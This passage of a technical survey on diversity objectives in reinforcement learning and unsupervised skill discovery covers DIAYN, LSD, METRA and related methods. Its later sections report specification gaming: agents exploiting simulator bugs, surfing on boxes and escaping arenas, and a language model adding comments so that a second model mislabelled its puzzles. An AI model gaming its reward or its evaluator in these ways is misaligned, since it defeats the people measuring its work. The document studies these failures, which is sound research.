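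A measure of distance between states is harder to optimise than a measure based on actions. Actions are the policy's direct output, so Parker-Holder and colleagues can calculate how each of the policy's weights affects an action-based measure. States also depend on the environment, so the policy has to learn to increase the distance between them by trial and error, using extra rewards. Fu and colleagues add that states usually have many more dimensions than actions, which may also make optimisation harder.

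The results favour state distance but do not show which form of it works best. When Fu and colleagues trained ten football policies in a three-against-one attack, they found an average of 5.7 strategies with the learned distance, 4.3 with the kernel and 2.3 with Zhou and colleagues' action-based method. But on the harder StarCraft map with 64 small enemies, the kernel produced a wider spread of states than the learned distance, scoring 0.072 against 0.056.

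The method of Masood and Doshi-Velez found 3.7 strategies with ten football policies. Fu and colleagues group its measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, with the occupancy measures that ignore distance. But with a kernel k, its square is

$$\mathbb{E}\,k(s_i,s_i')+\mathbb{E}\,k(s_j,s_j')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(s_i,s_j)$$

and the last term is the kernel measure again, up to a factor of 2. Distance therefore enters this measure as well, and Fu and colleagues even used the same kernel width and the same inputs for both methods. The other two terms reward a policy for staying close to its own states, which is a real difference between the measures. The methods also differ in how they set the weight on diversity. Fu and colleagues adjust it during training, but they gave the older method a fixed weight. When they fixed the weight in their own method, the number of strategies among four policies fell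 from 3.0 to 1.0. The adjustable weight may therefore explain much of the advantage over the older method.

Distance in coordinates is also only a rough guide to which differences matter. Two positions a few centimetres apart may lie on opposite sides of a wall or a table's edge. Fu and colleagues suggest measuring distance in a learned representation of the state instead, but leave this to later work.

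### Features unrelated to behaviour

A distance counts every feature of the state, even those unrelated to the policy's strategy. Suppose the agent in the grid can switch on a lamp at the start without penalty, and the state lists the lamp as 0 or 1 next to the agent's coordinates. Two policies follow the same zigzag, one with the lamp on and one with it off. Their states are 1 apart in each of the seven cells, so their earth mover's distance is 7, more than the 5.7 between two different zigzags. If the state records the lamp as 0 or 2, the distance rises to 14, more than the 11.3 between the zigzag and the boundary route. A robot's state mixes metres, radians and velocities, so the choice of units can also determine which differences dominate there. Similarly, a classifier can use small variations in joint angles to tell policies apart.

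Fu and colleagues admit that their measures can fail when a state contains many irrelevant features, and that the resulting strategies may then have "little visual distinction". They compare this with the noisy-TV problem from exploration research. Some exploration methods give an agent a bonus for seeing things it cannot predict, so the agent can collect the bonus forever by watching random static on a television. Similarly, two policies can score as diverse if one watches the static and the other looks at a blank wall, because their states differ greatly even though neither agent does anything of interest. Fu and colleagues note that measures over actions or occupancy do not solve this problem either.

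Fu and colleagues also tested how well the learned distance handles irrelevant inputs. In football, the normal inputs were the positions and velocities of the attackers and the ball. They added an equal number of random noise inputs, for 36 in total, and trained four policies in the three-against-one attack. The policies contained 3.0 distinct strategies on average, the same as without noise. Using the full observation of 115 numbers also gave 3.0. Fu and colleagues conclude that the learned function can filter out irrelevant inputs "to some extent".

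The test was easy, however, because restarts alone find almost as many strategies in this task. More importantly, random noise has the same distribution whatever the policy does, so a function of the noise alone has the same average value for both policies and cannot help f separate them. The lamp is different because the policy controls it. Training f on the two lamp policies would make it respond to the lamp, since nothing else separates them, and the reward would then encourage the policy to keep the lamp in its new position. The noise test therefore does not cover the irrelevant features that a policy can most easily exploit.

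Fu and colleagues ran the test only with the learned distance, and the kernel would probably have done worse. With 18 noise inputs of variance 1 and σ² = 0.02, the noise would multiply the average similarity between two states by about 10⁻¹⁸. Rescaling the reward could compensate for this factor in principle, but with limited samples the average would depend on the few pairs of states whose noise happened to match.

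A stronger demonstration computes the learned distance from camera images of a simulated humanoid. Each input consists of four 84-by-84-pixel images, and most individual pixels carry little information about the gait. The policies scored 0.62 for diversity in their joint torques, compared with 0.71 when the learned distance was computed directly from the robot's state. Their average return was higher, at about 4,414 compared with 3,763. The learned distance evidently captured useful information from the images, although a simulated camera view contains far less irrelevant movement than footage of a real street or kitchen.

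### Choosing the features by hand

The most direct way to remove irrelevant features is to leave them out of the measure. Fu and colleagues include only the states of the agent's own units in StarCraft, and only the attackers and the ball in football. This excludes some differences that could matter. Two StarCraft policies that kill the enemies in a different order but move their own units in the same way would be almost identical under the measure.

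Rho, Garg and colleagues select features much more narrowly in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025). They train a four-legged robot with a simple reward for moving forward and a diversity reward for its skills. The diversity reward uses only the height of the robot's body for crawling under a barrier and climbing onto a platform, and only its forward speed for leaping over a gap. The method learned all three tasks and did better than training on the task reward alone. An ordinary exploration bonus on the same features was less effective, so the choice of features does not fully explain the result.

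When body height is the only feature, twitching a leg earns no diversity reward unless it raises or lowers the body. A new way of crawling at the same height also earns none. Choosing this feature doesn't guarantee that the skills will work, either. During training for the crawling task, some skills lowered the body and passed under the barrier, while others made the robot jump and lose its balance. Both kinds change the body's height, so only the task reward favours the ones that work.

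Choosing features can also require knowing roughly what the solution looks like. Rho and colleagues trained a robot to jump off a vertical wall, rewarding it for following a path that specified its body's position but not its orientation. With this reward alone, the robot crashed into the wall with its back, for a return of about 5.0. Rho and colleagues saw that it needed a particular orientation to kick off the wall, so they applied the diversity reward to the three angles that describe orientation. The robot then completed the jump and earned 9.5. The method found the right orientation by itself, but people first had to work out that it should vary orientation. Rho and colleagues list the need to select features by hand as a limitation of their method.

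They also use diversity to find one good solution, so their success does not show that selected features preserve a varied set of solutions. In the leaping task, the share of random skill codes that produced a successful leap rose from 43% early in training to 97% later, as the skills converged on similar behaviour. This is convenient for someone who needs one working robot, but it leaves few alternatives.

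Selected features can still be noisy. Rho and colleagues found that too much observation noise made skill discovery unstable because it hid the differences on which the diversity reward depends. This does not contradict the football test, in which Fu and colleagues added noise alongside clean inputs that still carried all the information. A sensor error in body height, by contrast, changes the value that the measure compares. Rho and colleagues therefore let the robot discover its skills with little noise, then trained it for another 5,000 steps with more noise before testing the policy on a real robot.

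## Skills that a classifier can tell apart but an observer cannot

Choosing a distance between states, or the features it should cover, takes knowledge of the task. Skill discovery tries to avoid both choices by counting any difference that helps its classifier guess the skill as diversity. *Diversity is All You Need* presents this as an advantage, since nobody has to design a metric. But the classifier's success reflects only whether the skills differ, not by how much, so a set of skills can earn the highest possible score while a person watching them sees a single behaviour.

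### From mutual information to a reward

The method, known by its initials as DIAYN, maximises the mutual information between the state S and the code Z that selects the skill:

$$I(S;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)$$

The entropy H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z) measures the uncertainty about the code before anyone looks at the state, and H(Z|S) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Written as an average over the skills and the states they visit, the difference is

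$$I(S;Z)=\mathbb{E}_{z,s}\big[\log p(z\mid s)-\log p(z)\big]$$

Calculating p(z|s) exactly would require knowing how often every skill visits s, which is impractical when there are many states. DIAYN uses the classifier's estimate q(z|s) instead. The average can then only be too low, because the error is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q, which is never negative. Maximising this lower bound gives the policy the reward

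$$r_z(s)=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z)$$

Training alternates between the classifier and the policy, and both steps raise the same bound.

DIAYN keeps p(z) uniform throughout training, while an older method, Variational Intrinsic Control, learns it. *Diversity is All You Need* compares the two on a simulated running robot, where the older method soon sampled only a handful of skills. It sampled skills that were already distinct more often, so those skills also received more of the training.

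The full DIAYN objective has two more terms, which involve the action A:

$$I(S;Z)+H(A\mid S)-I(A;Z\mid S)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)+H(A\mid S,Z)$$

The subtracted term removes any information the actions give about the code beyond what the state gives. A robot gains nothing by gripping a cup harder without moving it, so duplicate actions cannot raise the score as they do in measures over actions. The last term on the right, which has a weight of 0.1 in the experiments, rewards each skill for acting as randomly as possible.

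### The log N ceiling

With N equally likely skills, −log p(z) equals log N, so the reward is log N + log q(z|s). A probability is at most 1, so the reward cannot exceed log N. Li, Blaes and colleagues (2022) note in *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* that a perfect classifier yields log N and one that ignores the trajectory yields zero. For four skills, the maximum is 1.39. The reward is already 1.28 when the classifier gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9, and 1.38 when it gives 0.99. After that, no change in behaviour can add more than about 0.01 per step.

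With the 1 kg mass on a frictionless track, a small difference between two skills is enough for a classifier to tell them apart. If the skills alternate their pushes in opposite phase, one keeps the mass slightly to the right of the starting point and the other keeps it slightly to the left, so the sign of the position identifies the skill from the first step on. Each skill earns a reward of log 2 ≈ 0.69 per step, although the two end only 2 cm apart. Two skills that push steadily in opposite directions end 1 m apart and earn exactly the same reward.

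This happens because mutual information does not change under scaling or any other invertible transformation of the states, as Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Lipschitz-Constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. Shrinking every movement of a robot by a factor of a thousand does not change the score. The objective therefore has infinitely many optima, and training tends to settle on whichever is easiest to reach. In practice, a neural network needs time to learn a very sharp boundary, so skills that differ only slightly may receive less reward at first. This gives some advantage to skills that are further apart, but the advantage disappears as the boundary sharpens.

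In *Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer*, Xie, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2020) imagine a four-legged robot that lifts one foot either 9 cm or 10 cm. The difference may hardly affect its gait, but a policy can use it to encode the skill. The classifier then identifies each skill with confidence, while the motions look the same to a person. They expect this especially when a powerful learned model of the environment predicts future states with high certainty, because even a tiny difference is then easy to detect. They also show a trained policy whose skills all turned the robot clockwise in the same way, despite the mutual-information reward used in training.

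### Four cells out of a hundred

*CIC* (Laskin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent with four skills in a ten-by-ten grid. If the agent chooses the skills equally often, H(Z) takes its maximum value of log 4. If each skill leads to a different neighbouring cell, the cell identifies the skill and H(Z|S) is zero. The mutual information is then log 4 ≈ 1.39, the most that four skills can achieve, even though the agent has explored only four of the hundred cells.

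Suppose instead that each skill visits all 25 cells in its own quarter of the grid equally often. The mutual information can also be written as H(S) − H(S|Z), which here equals log 100 − log 25 = log 4. Skills that each stay in one of four neighbouring cells get the same score, log 4 − 0, without covering the whole grid. Some methods use this second form because H(S) rewards visiting many states. Laskin and colleagues expect that to help at first, but once the classifier is accurate, the skills can again settle on neighbouring cells without lowering the score.

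The maximum rises with the number of skills. With 100 skills it is log 100 ≈ 4.61, and reaching it requires every cell to have its own skill. This guarantees full coverage but, as Laskin and colleagues note, amounts to memorising the grid. Full coverage is not guaranteed for a robot's joint angles, because they vary continuously and a hundred distinguishable postures can fit within a few degrees.

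*Diversity is All You Need* seems to reach the opposite conclusion about grids. It proves that the objective has a single optimum, in which the skills divide the cells evenly and each visits its own cells equally often. The results differ because DIAYN's objective includes an entropy term, which Laskin and colleagues leave out of their example. This term rewards random actions, so a skill that roams scores higher than one that stays on one cell, where the two would otherwise tie. The advantage is small at the weight DIAYN uses. With five actions (four moves and staying put), the entropy is at most log 5 ≈ 1.61, which adds 0.16 to the reward per step, compared with up to 1.39 for being recognisable.

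Randomness can still push skills apart, because a skill that moves at random must reach different states from the others to stay recognisable. If the force on the 1 kg mass is set randomly to +1 N or −1 N 50 times a second, the mass's position after one second has a standard deviation of about 8 cm. This spread would hide a 2 cm gap between two skills, so both would need a much stronger bias in opposite directions. The pressure to separate weakens as control becomes faster, because the random pushes cancel out more thoroughly. With 500 decisions a second, the standard deviation is only 2.6 cm.

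There is evidence that DIAYN learns skills that travel when they need to travel to differ. In one experiment, the agent starts in a narrow hallway that opens into a large room. The skills overlap in the hallway, where there is little space to differ, and separate once they reach the room, so they earn a low reward at first and a higher one later. On a robot with many joints, though, skills can nearly always differ without the robot going anywhere.

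### Why skills stand still

Park and colleagues explain what this leads to when the code z is a list of continuous numbers. If the classifier predicts a normal distribution around μ(s) with a variance of 1, its log probability is, up to a constant,

$$-\tfrac12\lVert z-\mu(s)\rVert^2$$

This is largest when μ(s) equals z, and μ can be any function the network can learn. Suppose that z has two components and μ multiplies two joint angles by ten. A skill with z = (1.5, −0.5) then has to hold one joint at 0.15 radians, or about 9°, and the other at −0.05 radians. A policy that ran to a different place for each z could not score higher. Holding a posture is also much easier to learn than running, so training usually finds the posture first and stays there. On the four-legged Ant, Park and colleagues report that DIAYN and a related method, DADS, learned only postures unless someone restricted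 the features.

The classifier can also discourage exploration. In familiar states, it may give the correct one of four skills a probability of 0.99, for a reward of 1.38. In a state that no skill has visited before, it may give each skill 0.25, for a reward of zero. Leaving a familiar posture then lowers the reward in the short run, even if the new region would make the skills easy to distinguish later. Li and colleagues describe this as a known problem of pessimistic exploration and counter it with a bonus for states on which several classifiers disagree. With two skills and two classifiers, the bonus is log 2 if each classifier assigns all its probability to a different skill. It is zero if they give the same probabilities, even if both rate the skills equally likely. The bonus draws the policy into new states, but it vanishes once the classifiers agree there, and it does not depend on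 how far the skills have moved apart.

The original results seem to conflict with this. *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN) reports that, without any task reward, a one-legged robot learned to balance and to hop in both directions, and Ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths. Laskin and colleagues offer an explanation based on how episodes end. In that paper's environments, an episode ends as soon as the robot loses its balance, so if the expected reward at each step is positive, a policy gains by staying upright, whatever the reward is for. They tested this on two versions of the one-legged robot. When falling ended the episode, DIAYN did better than a curiosity-based method, but an agent that simply received a reward of 1 at every step did best. When every episode lasted 1,000 steps, DIAYN and the constant reward both scored close to zero on the task, while the curiosity-based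 method did not.

With fixed episodes, DIAYN produced mostly frozen poses on a two-legged walker and a quadruped. Laskin and colleagues also measured how much the pretraining helped with later tasks. They trained each method for two million steps without a task reward and then for 100,000 steps with one. The table shows each robot's average return over four tasks, with ten runs per task.

| Robot | No pretraining | DIAYN | APT | CIC |
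|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 628 | 418 | 663 | 740 |
| Quadruped | 254 | 630 | 696 | 646 |
| Robot arm | 100 | 31 | 92 | 150 |

APT has no skills and rewards the agent for state changes unlike those it has seen before. CIC, the method of Laskin and colleagues, uses the same kind of reward but trains a policy with a 64-dimensional code, and uses a classifier only to learn the representation in which it measures novelty. DIAYN pretraining did worse than no pretraining on the walker and the arm, where the network presumably had to unlearn its poses. But it multiplied the return on the quadruped by about 2.5 and beat CIC on two of its four tasks. Poses can evidently be a useful start for a robot that must first get stable on its legs. The scores measure how quickly a policy adapts to a task, so they are only indirect evidence about the variety of the skills.

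Laskin and colleagues also added the classifier's output back into CIC's reward. Over eight tasks with three runs each, the mean score fell from 0.78 to 0.62. Nearly all of the drop came from the quadruped, where the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44, so DIAYN's good result on that robot does not show that adding its reward to CIC's helps there.

### Arms that never touch the object

Robot manipulation is especially prone to skills that are distinguishable but achieve nothing, because an object stays where it is until the robot touches it. Braun and colleagues pretrained policies with DIAYN, then trained them with the constrained diversity objective of DOMiNO. Their tasks included pushing a cube, flipping a cube and pressing a button, with five skills for each. Pretraining did not increase final diversity in these manipulation tasks. The classifier relied on joint angles, which the arm could vary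 in free space without affecting the object.

In the cube-pushing task, the positions of the robot's hand differed clearly from skill to skill, but the positions of the cube did not. Only one episode of one skill moved the cube. All other variation in the cube's position came from the simulator, which places it at random within 5 cm of a fixed point in each direction at the start of each episode. The classifier can immediately tell skills apart by how the arm moves through the air, whereas contact with the cube is rare at first and its effects are hard to predict.

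Braun and colleagues report that a classifier given only the position of the object, a cube, tends to overfit to noise and random starting positions. Early in training, the cube does not move, so its position contains no information about the skill. A classifier trained on a limited number of episodes can still memorise that the cube started 3 cm to the left when skill 4 was active. The policy cannot influence the starting position, so its reward is largely luck. The reward becomes useful only after the robot has learned to move the cube, which is what the pretraining was meant to teach.

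Restricting a robot's movements can make it safer to give the classifier a broad set of features. Li and colleagues train a quadruped on short, unlabelled clips of six movements, including a trot, a leap and a crawl. One network rewards the policy for moving like the clips, and a classifier rewards it for making the skills distinguishable. If the classifier receives only the motion of the robot's body, skills differ in how the body moves. If it also receives joint angles, skills can differ in gait, but arbitrary joint positions lose imitation reward. Because a person must supply recordings of sensible movements in advance, the method provides little evidence about what a policy could discover without them.

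Even skills that cover many states may not be useful. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) describes a navigation task in which the skills DIAYN learned before overfitting reached many different states, but none reached the goal.

### Noise on the classifier's input

Xie and colleagues deal with the raised foot by adding random noise to the classifier's input. If the noise on the height has a standard deviation of 5 cm, even the best possible classifier can distinguish 9 cm from 10 cm only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. To be right 95% of the time, it would need the heights to differ by about 16 cm, which a person could see.

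The noise therefore sets a minimum size for the difference between skills, which mutual information alone does not. But this minimum applies to each reading separately, and a policy can spread a difference over many readings. The classifier of Xie and colleagues receives a sequence of states, and a skill lasts ten steps. If the noise is independent at every step and the foot stays up, averaging ten readings reduces the necessary gap from 16 cm to about 5 cm. If the policy also shifts twelve coordinates at once, about 1.5 cm in each is enough. Using the same random offset for a whole sequence would prevent averaging over time but not over coordinates.

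The right amount of noise also depends on the feature. Noise that hides an irrelevant 5 cm twitch would also hide a fingertip moving from one button to the next. Rho and colleagues encountered a related problem when their quadruped learned unstably with noisy sensors. Adding noise also doesn't remove the ceiling on the reward. Once the gap between skills is several times the standard deviation of the noise, the classifier is nearly always right, so moving the skills further apart adds little reward. Nor does noise hide large but irrelevant differences, such as the position of an arm waving in free space.

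The evidence for the repair is thin. Xie and colleagues illustrate the collapse that occurs without noise using images from one policy. In a separate test on a quadruped that has to get up and walk, their method learned faster with the mutual-information reward than without it, but they did not vary the noise.

### Rewarding distance

A more thorough repair is to reward the size of the difference. Park and colleagues call their version LSD, for Lipschitz-constrained skill discovery. They start from the classifier reward but apply it to the change between the first and last state of an episode. With Δφ = φ(s_T) − φ(s₀), where φ is a learned function of the state, the reward expands to

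$$-\tfrac12\lVert z-\Delta\phi\rVert^2=\Delta\phi^\top z-\tfrac12\lVert\Delta\phi\rVert^2-\tfrac12\lVert z\rVert^2$$

The term Δφᵀz is large when the change points in the direction of the code. The next term holds the length of the change down, and it is the reason why a skill gains nothing by going further. The last is constant on average. LSD keeps only Δφᵀz. On its own, this would let φ grow without limit while the robot stood still, so LSD adds a constraint:

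$$\max_{\pi,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0))^\top z\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert\le\lVert x-y\rVert$$

φ can now change by at most as much as the state does, so a larger reward requires a larger movement. For the 1 kg mass, with its position as the state and codes of +1 and −1, the steady pushes earn 0.5 each and the alternating ones 0.01. The steady pushes end fifty times further apart than the alternating ones and earn fifty times the reward.

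Park and colleagues report that LSD covered more of the state space than DIAYN, DADS and another method, IBOL, in five simulated robotics environments, and did best on seven later tasks, such as walking to several goals in order. On Ant, LSD's skills moved the robot across the floor, while DIAYN's made it take up postures on the spot. LSD's high coverage is unsurprising because its training objective is close to coverage. The later tasks are better evidence that the extra movement is useful, although many of them also reward reaching distant places.

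LSD uses Euclidean distance, so it still depends on the units of the state. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a related failure in a task where a robot arm can push an object across a table. The positions of the gripper and the object are in the same units, but moving the gripper is far easier. Both LSD and DIAYN learned to move the gripper in many directions but not to push the object, so the behaviour was as simple as before despite the large distances.

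Their own method, CSD, therefore replaces the Euclidean distance with a measure of how unusual a change is under the current skills, −log q(s′|s). Here q is a learned model that predicts the next state s′ as a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ(s). Up to constants, the distance is

$$d(s,s')=(s'-\mu(s))^\top\,\Sigma(s)^{-1}\,(s'-\mu(s))$$

Each deviation thus counts relative to the usual amount of variation. If the gripper typically deviates from its predicted position by 2 cm per step and the object by 0.1 cm, a 2 cm deviation has a distance of 1 for the gripper and (2/0.1)² = 400 for the object. Once the robot has learned to push and the object typically deviates by 1 cm, the same deviation of the object has a distance of only 4. The reward for a movement therefore falls as the robot masters it, and training moves on to harder movements. Changing the units has no effect,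 because it rescales the deviation and its usual size together. Park and colleagues also prove that d need not be a true distance, because the constraint on φ automatically enforces a true distance that is never larger than d.

CSD learned to push the object in different directions without hand-chosen features, which Park and colleagues believe no earlier method had achieved in this environment. But rare changes need not be important. If a robot's state includes a lamp that switches on in one step out of a hundred, and the model cannot predict when, switching it on has a distance of about 100. Training would then push the policy toward the lamp as strongly as toward a useful object that is equally hard to move. The distance also changes during training, so high values from different points in training do not mean the same thing, and the distance is a poor score for comparing finished sets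 of skills even though it can guide training.

### Measuring distance in time

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, count how many steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. This temporal distance depends only on how the environment works, so it is the same whether the state consists of joint angles or camera images. Their derivation starts again from mutual information, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(s,z) and p(s)p(z), that is, between the actual combinations of states and codes and those that would arise if the two were independent. They replace this divergence with a Wasserstein distance, the kind that Fu and colleagues use to compare pairs of policies. After some simplifications, the objective is the same as that of LSD, but with a different constraint:

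$$\max_{\pi,\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\big(\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big)^\top z\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(s')\rVert\le1$$

The constraint applies to every pair of states one step apart, so φ can change by at most 1 per step. If a leg takes ten steps to reach its limit, a skill that holds a posture can earn at most 10 from that leg, however often it twitches afterwards. A skill that runs in one direction for 200 steps can earn up to 200. In the ten by ten grid, let φ be the coordinates of a cell and let the four codes point up, down, left and right. A skill that stops at the neighbouring cell earns 1, and one that walks from the middle to the edge earns 4 or 5.

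The same limit reduces the influence of several irrelevant features. A lamp that switches on in one step can contribute at most 1, whether the state records off and on as 0 and 1 or as 0 and 1,000. Random noise can jump between any two values in one step, so it can also contribute at most 1. Irrelevant features that change slowly remain a problem. If the robot can turn an unimportant dial for 200 steps, the dial counts as much as a run across the room.

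Park and colleagues tested METRA in five locomotion and manipulation environments. To their knowledge, it was the first method to discover varied locomotion for a simulated quadruped and a humanoid from camera images without a task reward. They also found that methods that only seek new states failed to cover Ant's state space. They suggest that such methods can keep finding new combinations of joint angles indefinitely.

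METRA avoids that by learning only a few directions of change and, by design, leaving out the rest. On Ant, it learns to run in all directions but doesn't cover every leg pose. This matters to a user who wants several gaits for the same route, because a robot that walks to the door ends up in nearly the same place as one that hops there. LSD has the same limitation. In both methods, the rewards for the individual steps add up to the change between the first and last states, so a complete lap around the room earns nothing. Neither method therefore rewards learning clockwise and anticlockwise laps as separate skills, even though any observer could tell them apart.

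## Simulator faults and unwanted behaviour as sources of difference

Rewarding distance keeps skills from standing still, but it also rewards a simulator error that hurls the robot across the map. The problem is clearest in novelty search, which ignores the task and selects whatever differs most from earlier runs. A common novelty score is the average distance to the k most similar earlier runs:

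$$N(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert b(x)-b(x_i)\rVert$$

Here b(x) describes the behaviour in run x, for example by the robot's final position. If k = 3 and a robot on a straight track ends all its ordinary runs within 10 m of the start, an ordinary run scores at most 20, because no two of them end more than 20 m apart. Once earlier runs have ended at every metre of that range, a new ordinary run scores at most 1. If an error in the collision code then throws the robot 1,000 m, that run scores at least 990. Another throw, of 900 m, still scores at least (100 + 890 + 890)/3 ≈ 627, although it exploits the same error. The search can therefore collect throws of different lengths for a long time before an ordinary run is novel enough to compete.

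Adding the task reward helps little when the novelty score has no upper limit. With a novelty bonus of weight 1, a policy that walks well and earns a return of 100 totals at most 120, while a thrown robot that earns no return totals at least 990. A near-optimality constraint would exclude the thrown robot unless the task rewards distance travelled, because the throw would then raise the return too, as the wrap-around error does in the grid.

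Some diversity measures limit the reward for a throw caused by a simulator fault. These include the classifier reward, which cannot exceed log N, and the kernel measure of Fu and colleagues. METRA allows a reward of at most 1 per step, so a throw of 1,000 m in a single step receives no more than a good step forward, whereas LSD can give it a reward of 1,000. Under a limited measure, training can still favour a fault when earlier policies already use the ordinary solutions, but the fault has no advantage over an ordinary behaviour that is equally new and equally easy to find.

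### Cases with a reward for difference

Most documented cases come from two collections of anecdotes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 from machine learning more widely. The anecdotes were chosen because they were surprising, so they cannot show how often such cases occur. Many also involve no reward for difference, so they cannot show what diversity pressure does.

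Several of the cases that do involve such a reward come from quality-diversity search, which looks for the best solution of every kind. One such algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best solution it finds for each cell. Lehman and colleagues describe a team that used it to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. Each cell stood for a different combination of how long each foot touched the ground. The team thought the robot couldn't walk without any foot touching the ground, but the search filled that cell with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The demand for difference produced this gait, because the cell accepts only gaits that don't use the feet. However, Lehman and colleagues mention no error in the simulated physics, and the team had overlooked a possible way to walk.

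Dharna and colleagues report similar behaviour in a simulated humanoid. The aim was again to find gaits covering every possible proportion of foot contact. Episodes in such tasks normally end when the torso drops below a set height, but the researchers removed this rule to see what would happen. The humanoid fell over at once and slid forward on its hips with its torso and hands in the air, so its feet hardly touched the ground. Dharna and colleagues class this as exploiting a bug in the physics engine, but they describe only the removal of the height rule.

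In another case from Lehman and colleagues, MAP-Elites searched for ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected only clumsy pushing. The search found a way to hit the box so that it forced the gripper's fingers apart and became stuck between them, which let the arm carry it around. This case comes closest to a simulator fault, since a real gripper might not give way like that, but the account leaves unclear whether it was one.

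Curiosity rewards have led to similar results. An agent for the game Pokémon Red received a reward whenever the screen did not closely match any earlier one. According to Dharna and colleagues, it left the first room and then stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. The game worked as intended, but these small changes were enough to earn the reward for exploration. The agent began to explore the rest of the map once its developer required a larger difference between screens.

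The fault can also lie in the program that measures diversity. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required, with the aim of filling an archive with every combination of ten skills. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that listed skills the code did not need. The second model copied these skills into its labels, and most of the archive filled with mislabelled, irrelevant code. The researchers solved the problem by showing the labelling model only the code.

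None of these five cases clearly depends on an error in simulated physics, so the claim that diversity pressure leads to such errors is supported more by the arithmetic of unlimited scores than by documented examples.

### Cases with a reward for the task alone

The best-known simulator exploits come from a hide-and-seek experiment that did not reward agents for behaving differently. Two teams played in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls, one rewarded for hiding and the other for finding them. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the playground at first had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers then enclosed the area and penalised agents for leaving it. Later, seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter, because agents could propel themselves even when they were not touching the ground.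 Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Competition made each team look for new strategies, but a new strategy earned reward only if it helped the team win.

The table lists other exploits that arose from the pursuit of a task score.

| What the search had to do | What it found | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Move a soft robot across the ground | Very small bodies made the simulator take longer time steps, so they sank into the ground and the correcting force pushed them along | Lehman and colleagues |
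| Jump | Creatures knocked corners of their own bodies together, and a collision error launched them | Lehman and colleagues |
| Brake a landing aircraft gently | A force too large for the computer to store counted as zero | Lehman and colleagues |
| Score points in the video game Q*bert | A bug raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million | Lehman and colleagues |
| Survive in a neural network's imitation of the game Doom | The agent moved in ways that stopped the imitation's monsters from shooting | Dharna and colleagues |
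| Win battles in StarCraft II | Units left the area under the agents' control, and the game's own program took over the fight | Dharna and colleagues |

These cases show that an ordinary optimiser can find faults in widely used simulators, though they are not evidence about diversity pressure. They also give some idea of where the faults lie. When Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures in the 1990s, his simulator handled typical motion well, but some creatures learned to twitch small body parts very fast, which gave them energy from nowhere.

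Lehman and colleagues trace this to the Euler method, which calculates each step from the positions and velocities at its start. For a limb that swings like a mass on a spring, with angular frequency ω, a step of length δt multiplies the energy by

$$1+\omega^2\,\delta t^2$$

With steps of 0.01 s, a slow swing at ω = 1 per second gains about 1% in energy over one second. A fast swing at ω = 20, or about three swings a second, grows 50-fold in energy in the same time. Simulators of this type are therefore least accurate in fast, unusual motion, and a search guided by a novelty score moves toward such motion once it has covered ordinary motion.

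### Valid physics, unwanted behaviour

Fixing the simulator would not stop a robot from rolling on its head, because rolling is physically possible. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-legged simulated cheetah that learns to roll in all directions. When trained from camera images with the skill-discovery method METRA, the cheetah flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. METRA rewards rolling far as much as running, and its reward does not include the damage that rolling would do to a real machine.

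Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, report that METRA also taught a simulated quadruped mainly to roll, and they list tripping among the risky behaviours that skill discovery can produce. Because METRA is designed to cover the whole area, it also sends the robot into a region that the researchers have marked as dangerous as readily as anywhere else. In both cases an observer would agree that the skills are different, so better measures of difference cannot solve the problem. Someone has to state what is unwanted.

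### Instruction videos and foundation-model scores

Kim and colleagues show the algorithm what is wanted with eight short videos, four of desirable and four of undesirable behaviour. A classifier learns to estimate the probability p̂ that a change from one state to the next comes from a desirable video. The method, DoDont, then multiplies METRA's reward by this estimate:

$$r=\hat p(s,s')\,\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^\top z$$

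Given videos of running as desirable examples and of random movements as undesirable ones, the quadruped learned to run upright. It ran in all directions, although the videos showed only a few. One video of each kind was enough for it to learn to run, but learning took much longer without the undesirable examples.

Kim and colleagues also tried a handwritten reward that favoured running and penalised flipping. The cheetah learned poorly from it, apparently because running sometimes triggered the penalty for flipping. But for avoiding a hazardous area, a handwritten reward of 1 on the safe side and 0 on the other worked better than the videos. Videos seem most useful for behaviour that is easy to show but hard to define. They have to come from the same simulated environment, which limits their use elsewhere.

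Yang and colleagues' method, FoG, replaces the videos with foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of text or images. If the state consists of numbers, a chatbot writes a short scoring program. For the cheetah, the program checks whether the body has tilted by more than 90°. If the state is an image, a model that matches pictures with text determines whether "agent stands normally" or "agent flips over" describes it better. FoG then multiplies METRA's reward by 1 if the state is acceptable and by 0 if it is not.

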